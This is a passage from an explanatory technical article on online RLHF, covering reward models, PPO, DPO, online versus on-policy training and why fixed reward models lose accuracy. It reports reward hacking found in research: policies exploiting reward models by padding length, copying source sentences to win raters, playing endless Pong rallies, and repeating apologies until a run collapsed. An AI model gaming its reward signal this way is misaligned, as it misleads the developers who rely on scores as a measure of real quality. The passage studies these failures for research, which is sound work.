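# Online RLHF with a Reward Model Updated on the Policy's Own Responses

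## How a language model is trained from preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to a collection of these judgements, then train the language model to write responses that score highly under the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues described this pipeline for language models in 2019, and developers use it mostly for qualities that are hard to define with a rule, such as tone or helpfulness. In the basic pipeline, developers collect the judgements once, before they start training the language model on the reward model's scores. In online RLHF with an updated reward model, raters keep judging the language model's new responses during this training, and developers use those judgements to update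 the reward model.

### Policy, preference labels and reward model

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software uses the logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

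Preference training starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is a pretrained model that has been further trained with next-token prediction on example responses, typically written by people. Without this stage, a model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a pretrained Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with text about state governors, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.

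To collect a preference label, developers sample two responses to the same prompt, traditionally both from the SFT model, and ask a person or a separate AI judge which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find such relative judgements easier to give than expert demonstrations. However, each label carries little information, because it records only which response was preferred, not by how much.

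The reward model turns these labels into a score r(x, y) for any single response. It is usually a language model itself, often a copy of the SFT model, with one added layer that converts the internal state at the last token into a number. Since the labels contain no scores, fitting one takes an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Most work uses the rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

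P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A score gap of 1.25 means a 78% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance.

Fitting then amounts to choosing the reward model's parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For a pair in which y_w won and y_l lost, the loss is

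loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.25 higher than the other. If the higher-scoring response is labeled as preferred, the loss is 0.25 and training on the pair changes the scores only slightly. If the other response is labeled as preferred, the loss is 1.50 and the gradient on the score gap is about three and a half times as large, in the opposite direction. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train on the labels for a single pass, because further passes risk overfitting.

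The rule uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states formally that preference data determine a reward function only up to an added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

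### The objective of policy training

With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts from a training set and responses that the policy itself writes. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. This is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. At β = 0.1, a response that is 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about half a point of reward.

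Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model learned from responses of roughly the kind the SFT model writes, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. A policy that moves too far from the SFT model can therefore get high scores for poor text, which is the start of over-optimisation. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy rewarded on score alone does best by putting all its probability on a single top-scoring answer. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as developers moved towards training on problems with checkable answers, and that many versions of RLHF code adapted for reasoning switch them off.

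### REINFORCE and PPO

A language model generates text by choosing discrete tokens, so the reward cannot be differentiated through the response with respect to the policy's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead sample responses and increase the probability of those that receive high rewards.

REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, is the simplest of them. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the response's share of the KL penalty is subtracted to give a net reward R. The training step then moves the parameters along (R − b) · ∇log π(y | x), where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the response more probable and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The step therefore makes a response more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. As long as b does not depend on the response itself, subtracting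 it makes individual steps less noisy without changing the average step. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. If four responses receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the last is 0.53 above the average of the other three and gains the most probability, the first is 0.4 below its baseline, and the third equals its baseline and so contributes nothing to the step.

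Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, treats each token as a separate action. A further network, the value function, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. That prediction serves as the baseline, and the amount by which the estimated return exceeds it is the token's advantage A. PPO also takes several training steps on one batch of responses, during which the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. It corrects for the drift with an importance weight ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, and it maximises

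min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 1.2 times what it was when the policy sampled the token, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Tokens whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still receive the full correction. Clipping is needed because maximising the weighted reward without a limit can produce destructively large changes to the policy.

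Whether language models need all of this machinery is disputed. PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO guards against instabilities that rarely arise when training starts from a capable pretrained model. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did not meaningfully affect learning. A REINFORCE-style method without PPO's extra parts beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate across their summarisation and dialogue tasks. They tested Llama and Pythia models of modest size, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The widely used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) combines elements of both approaches, with a baseline taken from a group of responses, as in RLOO, and a clipped ratio, as in PPO.

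Under either algorithm, the policy generates new responses throughout training. The reward model alone scores them, including kinds of response that were absent from the labelled pairs, so no rater needs to see them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimises the same objective without using a separate reward model or sampling responses during training.

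It begins with the policy that would maximise the objective exactly, for a given reward function r:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. At β = 0.1, an extra half point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 150. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every text the model could write, so the formula does not yet give a usable training method.

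The next step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function is thus β times a log-probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone.

The last step substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry rule. Since that rule uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the troublesome Z(x) cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss from before, with the policy's own log-ratio in place of the score:

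loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Developers can minimise this directly on labelled pairs, much as they would train a classifier. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the step is larger when r̂ ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

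The quantity r̂ is a reward model because it gives any response a score, and differences between its scores predict preferences. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit reward model. Training on new preference labels updates both together, because they share the same parameters. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1.25 between two responses' scores means the policy has shifted the odds between them by a factor of about 270,000 relative to the reference model. Spread over a few hundred tokens, that is a change of a few per cent in each token's probability.

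A weakness of the DPO loss is that it depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. Lambert describes this as a known pattern in DPO training, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses outside the labelled pairs. He also reports that DPO did slightly worse than policy-gradient methods in several comparisons, though developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple.

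### Gold reward models in place of human raters

Testing any of these methods properly requires knowing the true quality of the policy's responses at many points during training, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced a substitute in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that much later work has adopted. They treated the scores of an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of responses. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they trained a policy against one of the smaller models and measured its gold score during training. Other experiments use a known scoring rule in place of the gold reward model.

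The gold model is generally much larger than the model that learns from it. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the learned model to capture completely. Using a gold model lets researchers answer questions that would otherwise require many human ratings. For example, Gao and colleagues could check whether the KL penalty improves the policy at a given distance from its starting point. They found that it did not in their PPO runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

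The gold score cannot reveal errors in the gold model itself. If the gold model overrates long answers, the experiment counts long answers as better. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their set-up captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels but misses the one between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models resemble one another, so results may not transfer to human raters. A learned model can probably imitate a similar model more easily than it can imitate a crowd of people, which would make the experiments look too favourable.

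Their gold labels were also perfectly consistent, with the higher-scoring response always winning, whereas human raters contradict themselves and each other. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compared consistent labels with labels drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The two kinds of label differed in 33.6% of 300,000 cases. With the random labels, the gold score still grew with the number of labels along a similar curve, though the fit was slightly looser. This noise follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, while human choices may not. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and the paper leaves tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

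## What makes preference training online: fresh responses, fresh labels and an updated reward model

Researchers use "online" for several arrangements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call a method online if the policy trains on responses it has just generated, even if the model that judges them was trained on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues use "online RLHF" for a loop in which developers also collect new preference labels in every round and refit the reward model to them. "Online DPO" also has more than one meaning. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it means DPO on new responses scored by a reward model, while in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a separate language model compares the new responses directly.

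Three tests separate these arrangements:

- **Fresh responses:** did the current policy, or a version only slightly older, write the responses that a training step uses?
- **Fresh labels:** does an outside source (a human rater, a user or a separate AI judge) compare some of those responses while training is under way?
- **Updated reward model:** do developers train the reward model on the fresh labels, so that the policy's later training depends on them?

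A company can collect fresh labels without updating a reward model. Lambert notes that companies that ask users to choose between two responses may use the choices only to evaluate their models.

Ordinary PPO trains on fresh responses, but no rater labels them and the reward model is not updated. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained some summarisation policies this way. They fitted a reward model to 60,000 labels on the original language model's text, then used it to score about 2 million responses from each policy. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, describe such methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences.

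The confusion comes partly from reinforcement learning outside language models. An agent that plays a game online receives the game's true reward for each new move, so it keeps getting new information about the goal. Tang and colleagues point out that online RLHF, in their sense, has no access to the true reward, because its reward model learned from the same labelled pairs that an offline method would use. Fresh responses can still help without new labels. In their experiments, training on fresh responses reached a higher peak quality than offline training on all four datasets, as judged by a gold preference model.

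### Online and on-policy

Preference training is online if the data arrive during training instead of before it, and on-policy if the current policy wrote the responses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also draws this distinction, but many papers merge the two ideas. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines online preference training as training on the current policy's responses with immediate feedback. That feedback can come from a reward model, so ordinary PPO counts as online under this definition.

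Data can be online without being on-policy. In the loop that Chen and colleagues describe, each round adds one new labelled pair, and the reward model trains on all the pairs collected so far. At round 100, the current policy has generated the responses in only one of the 100 pairs, and earlier versions generated the rest. Offline data can be on-policy at the first training step if raters labelled the SFT model's responses beforehand, because the policy is still the SFT model. Guo and colleagues note that the data stops being on-policy as soon as the policy changes.

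Being on-policy is also a matter of degree. Ziegler and colleagues took four PPO steps on each batch, so the last step used responses from a policy three updates old. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) controls this delay with a setting s, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates responses. At s = 1 training is fully online, and larger values move it towards offline training. Lambert reports that people who collect preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean that the responses come from the current family of models.

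A response's probability under the policy is one measure of how far it is from on-policy. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, used as the policy, gave clearly lower probabilities to responses from PaLM 2 S than to its own.

### Two reward models in online DPO

In DPO, "updating the reward model" can mean updating the implicit reward model or a separate one. The implicit reward changes with every policy update, even in offline DPO on a fixed dataset, so a change in it doesn't mean there is new information about preferences. A separate reward model has its own parameters, which change only when developers train it.

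Suppose a fixed reward model overrates length and scores a padded answer above a concise one. If it labels the pairs for online DPO, the training step moves both the policy and its implicit reward towards padding, and the reward model will label that pair the same way in every later round. If a human rater prefers the concise answer instead, a DPO step on that label moves the policy and its implicit reward in the right direction. But if the separate reward model labels the next thousand pairs, it will still score padded answers too highly unless the developers also train it on the rater's choice. D2PO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, trains both the policy and a separate reward model on the new labels.

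A separate reward model is not always necessary. Chen and colleagues show that the loop they analyse can combine fitting the reward model and training the policy against it into a single policy update on the accumulated labels. DPO with outside labels on fresh responses therefore still updates a reward model, but only an implicit one.

### How common methods compare

| Method | Fresh responses | Fresh outside labels | Reward model updated on those labels |
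|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No; the implicit reward changes, but only on old labels |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model as labeller | Yes | No; all labels are silver | No; the implicit reward learns from silver labels |
| Online DPO, AI judge as labeller | Yes | Yes | Implicit reward only |
| Batched or iterative DPO | At the start of each batch | Only if a person or separate AI judge labels the batch | Implicit reward only, and only with outside labels |
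| PPO with periodic relabelling | Yes | Yes, at intervals | Yes, a separate reward model |
| Self-rewarding training | At the start of each round | No; the policy judges its own responses | No; the implicit reward learns from the policy's own judgements |

The "iterative DPO" entry depends most on the details of the version, because the name describes only the timing. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a version that divides the prompts into subsets. For each subset, developers freeze the policy, generate two responses to every prompt, use a reward model to pick the better one, and train the policy on the result. This version gets no fresh outside labels, however many rounds it runs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies a version that does get fresh outside labels, because an annotator labels each new batch.

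The boundary between an AI judge and a fixed reward model is also blurry, since developers usually leave the judge's parameters unchanged too. The judge counts as an outside source because its verdicts do not come from the labels that developers collected earlier on the SFT model's responses. By the same reasoning, a ready-made reward model that another developer trained on different data is closer to an AI judge than to a reward model fitted to those labels. Both the AI judge and the ready-made reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar responses.

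### Updating the reward model in games and simulated robotics

Updating the reward model during training is older than RLHF for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and trained on the reward model's predictions, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. This system passes all three tests, with clips of behaviour in place of written responses.

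They asked for comparisons less often as training went on, so that after twice as many steps, people answered about half as many queries per unit of time. The reward model needed to be good early on, but it also had to adapt as the agent reached new situations.

To test whether the timing of comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran versions that collected them all at the beginning of training. These performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The researchers attribute this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward, so that maximising it led to bizarre behaviour. Rater error cannot explain the result, because these tests used synthetic labels computed from the true reward, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

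The result may overstate the problem for language models. A game agent starts with random behaviour, so early clips contain little skilled play for the reward model to learn from. An SFT model already writes reasonable responses before preference training begins.

### The first comparison for language models

Ziegler and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their raters chose the best of four responses, and the reward model learned from these choices through an extension of the Bradley-Terry loss. In the offline runs all the responses came from the original model. In the online runs the raters kept judging the policy's new responses, on a schedule that set how many labels had to arrive before the policy could generate its n-th response:

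labels required = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training, and N is the final total. Raters had to provide 75% of the additional N − N₀ labels by halfway through the run, and training paused if they fell behind. The researchers fitted the reward model once before policy training and then retrained it 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass through all the labels collected so far.

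Online collection made no clear difference on two tasks that asked for a continuation in a particular style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies split the raters' preferences 50–50 for positive sentiment and 52–48 for vivid description. The researchers suggest that such tasks may need very little data.

On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the online policy's summary to the offline policy's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which does not match its results table.) Each comparison covered 1,024 texts, so the choice of texts is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs could explain some of it, since human labels made it too expensive to repeat the runs. For instance, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to the one trained with 30,000 on 60% of posts. An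 automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries favoured online collection by about three points on news and barely at all on Reddit. The researchers warn that even the larger gap may be mostly noise.

The raters who judged the final summaries also came from the workforce that had supplied the training labels. The online policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. The researchers disagreed with the raters, and suspected that some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The 64% and 65% therefore show that online collection fitted the policy more closely to these raters' preferences, but not that it produced better summaries.

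### Why many later pipelines collected labels once

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online collection was necessary for their best summarisation results, but planned to stop collecting labels this way. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any of them could break the whole run. Quality control was even harder. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time the system identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels.

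They proposed collecting labels in batches as a compromise. In each round, they would collect labels, train the reward model, and then train the policy with the reward model frozen. The next round would start with labels on the new policy's responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted large batches and worked more closely with their raters. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Confusingly, they call their batch approach the "offline setting", although they alternated between collecting labels and retraining on everything gathered so far, and their comparisons included summaries from the current policy.

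Many other developers collected labels only once, largely because of cost. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as online by nature but offline in practice, since keeping people in the loop is usually too expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Responses from a language model take longer to read and often need skilled raters. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. Developers have to book work in specialist fields such as mathematics weeks ahead, so they cannot easily postpone collection until the policy is ready. Many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. DPO made relying on a single dataset even more attractive.

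Collecting labels only once never became universal, and production systems rarely stop after a single pass, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Recent research has also returned to updating during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, using a variant of REINFORCE. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The updates can't be credited with the whole reduction in labels, because the method also models the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which responses to compare.

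## Why a reward model trained once loses accuracy as the policy changes

Suppose that the true reward for a response depends only on its length u, in hundreds of words, and equals 4u − u². The reward then rises up to 200 words and falls beyond that. The reward model's score is w · u, so it can learn only that longer is better or that longer is worse.

The SFT model writes responses of 50 and 100 words, with true rewards of 1.75 and 3. The gap is 1.25, so under the Bradley-Terry rule raters prefer the longer response 78% of the time. With enough labels, fitting the reward model gives w = 2.5, which reproduces that percentage, so the reward model makes no error on the SFT model's responses.

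Policy training then lengthens the responses, because longer ones score higher. The true reward is 3.75 at 250 words and 3 at 300 words, so raters prefer the longer response only 32% of the time. Fitting the reward model to these pairs would give w = −1.5. The old model still predicts a 78% chance that raters prefer the longer response, so it ranks every such pair wrongly. It also scores a 300-word response three times as high as a 100-word one, though the longer response is no better.

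When raters compare responses of lengths a and b, in hundreds of words, the correct value of w is 4 − (a + b), so it depends on which lengths they compare. For responses of 50 and 100 words, w is 2.5, and a million more labels at those lengths would not change it.

### The inconsistency argument

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this point in general form. Their argument has three premises:

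1. The reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, whatever its parameters.
2. Its best-fitting parameters therefore depend on which responses the raters labelled.
3. Training changes which responses the policy writes.

The parameters that best fit the SFT model's responses are therefore generally not the best ones for the current policy's responses. Labeling more of the SFT model's responses does not help, because the estimate only gets closer to the wrong parameters. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The policy gradient uses the reward model's scores, so it is generally inconsistent too, and training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and steps.

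Let L(θ) be the reward model's average loss on pairs from the current policy, θ_old the parameters that minimise the loss on the SFT model's pairs, and θ_new the parameters that minimise L. Then L(θ_old) ≥ L(θ_new) by definition, and equality is guaranteed only while the policy is still the SFT model. The size of the gap doesn't follow from the inequality, but in the length example it is large. On the longer responses, the old reward model has a loss of 1.10, compared with 0.63 for the best fit and 0.69 for a model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

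Ackermann and colleagues also ran a small simulation. The policy picks a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. At first, the reward model ranks most pairs of the policy's points in the same order as the true reward. Its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward of the policy's points rises and then falls. When the policy is a language model, measuring this accuracy requires labels on the new responses, which Singhal and colleagues gathered in their D2PO experiments.

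### If the reward model could be exact

The premise most open to doubt is that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement, because a large language model is far more flexible than a straight line. Suppose the reward model in the length example could also use u², and raters compared responses of 50, 75 and 100 words. With unlimited labels, it would recover 4u − u² and be right about 300-word responses, even though no rater had seen one. The policy could then change without making the reward model wrong.

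Even a reward model that can fit a curve can miss it when labels are limited. Raters would be expected to prefer 75 words to 50 in 66.5% of cases, and 100 words to 75 in 63.7%. Only this small difference shows that the benefit of length is shrinking. If both measured rates happened to be 65%, the fit would again be a straight line and would favour longer responses at every length. With 1,000 labels on each of the two pairs, chance would hide the curve completely or reverse it about 9% of the time. The resulting error would be too small to matter among short responses but large at 300 words.

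Aouad and colleagues prove that a shortage of labels limits improvement even without any restriction on the form of the reward model. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and s the standard deviation of the true reward, then

average gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

In the experiments, the best gold score that selection could reach with M labels grew roughly as √(log M). If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 600 labels to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a label gives no information about responses outside its pair, whereas real reward models do generalise from one response to another. The proof also assumes that developers choose the pairs without information about the rewards, so it does not cover online collection.

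There is also reason to think the mismatch is real for reward models of any size. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

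They prove that whenever preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry rule, the best-fitting scores depend on the policy that produced the labelled responses. This holds even if the reward model can give every response its own score, because the fit matches each response's average win rate against that policy's responses. If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, each wins half the time and all three get the same score. If, after training, it produces C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, B wins 54% of the time, C 50% and A 46%, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. B then gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B.

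### Pairwise preference models

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. They argue that a reward model's score implicitly compares a response with those in its training data, so the score changes when those responses change. A pairwise model makes the comparison explicitly. Given unlimited data and enough flexibility, its best prediction is the share of people who prefer the first response, which doesn't depend on how often any policy writes either one. Developers could therefore keep the same model from round to round and train it further on new labels, instead of relearning the scores.

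They caution that with limited data or an imperfect model, the predictions still depend on which responses raters compared, because predictions are more accurate where there are more labels. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model, but their summarisation experiments do not test that expectation.

In the length example, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, so cycles don't cause the failure. A pairwise model that predicts σ(w · (u − u′)) takes both lengths as input but makes exactly the same mistake as the reward model. To avoid it, the model would have to learn that the value of extra length depends on how long the two responses already are, and the SFT model's responses contain little evidence of that.

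Pairwise judges can also fail in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to compare short stories, using labels from a larger "gold" judge with 32 billion parameters. They then kept each judge fixed and used its verdicts to train a policy with online DPO. The gold judge was used to rate the policies on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players from game results. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same model before it had learned from the gold judge's labels ended higher, at 542.

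Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of which judge would work best. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues did not measure the judges' accuracy on the policy's new stories, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from lost accuracy. Their gold judge is also imperfect and agreed with Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs.

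### Over-optimisation

In the length example, the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has peaked. This is over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement of it with their gold reward model. In their main experiments they trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with PPO and no KL penalty, against fixed reward models fitted to 90,000 labels. The gold score rose and then fell, while the reward model's own score kept climbing. The gain in gold score followed the curve

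gain = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point. The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly that rate declines. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

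Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the policy could train further before its quality declined. More labels also helped, but four passes over the same labels gave no better gold scores than one pass. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the smaller policy.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The fitted gain was d · (α − β · d). They chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the form than a good fit to data they had already seen.

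"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" distinguishes two sources of error in a reward model's score. The first is random noise. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in score is real. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so this noise cannot explain the decline in true reward that the paper reports. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the second source, responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and gives length as an example. In other experiments it mentions, policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

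The curve can also be used to predict the gain from updating the reward model. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, fitting a new reward model to fresh labels before each one. Each round contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and the sum exceeds the single-round gain by β · d · log k. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

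Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for marking responses. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept producing them until the training run collapsed.

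The decline does not always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward is wrong but harmless, because it still ranks all responses correctly. Mild optimisation may also stop before the peak. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall with best-of-n sampling up to n = 256, a KL divergence of about 4.5.

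In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's rewards stayed accurate as the policy's answers changed. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers. But the run was short, and the task had an answer key. Judging correctness may also be more stable than judging tone or helpfulness, where a feature such as length can be good in one range and bad in another.

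### Shrinking differences between rewards

A reward model can also become less useful without reversing its rankings. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled two responses from the policy to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in training, and calculated the difference between their rewards. The variance of the differences shrank as training went on, so the reward model was giving increasingly similar scores to responses to the same prompt. With the scores scaled to between 0 and 1, most differences lay between 0 and 0.2.

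Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell the new responses apart, and they propose MetaRM to restore it. Smaller differences between scores do weaken the training signal in policy-gradient methods. But the responses may also have become more alike, since policy training tends to reduce variety, and nearly identical responses should get nearly identical scores. Separating these explanations would require outside raters to label the same pairs. If they still clearly preferred one response in pairs with almost equal scores, the reward model would be failing to distinguish them.

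A large difference between two scores doesn't prove that the reward model ranks the responses correctly either. In the length example, the difference is 1.25 both before and after the policy changes. The reward model is therefore as confident on the long responses as on the short ones, even though it ranks the long ones incorrectly.

### Why a KL penalty limits both damage and improvement

The KL penalty guards against these errors by keeping the policy near the SFT model. In the length example, a strong penalty might hold responses at around 100 words. The reward model would still rank them correctly, but the true reward would stay near 3, below the 4 that a 200-word response earns. With a weaker penalty, the policy could reach 200 words and then exceed that length. The reward model's score rises steadily as responses get longer, so developers can't tell from it where to stop.

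Aouad and colleagues show that the cost is unavoidable. For a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K, and with normally distributed true rewards, the average gain is at most K/t + t · s²/2 for every positive t. Choosing the t that makes this smallest gives
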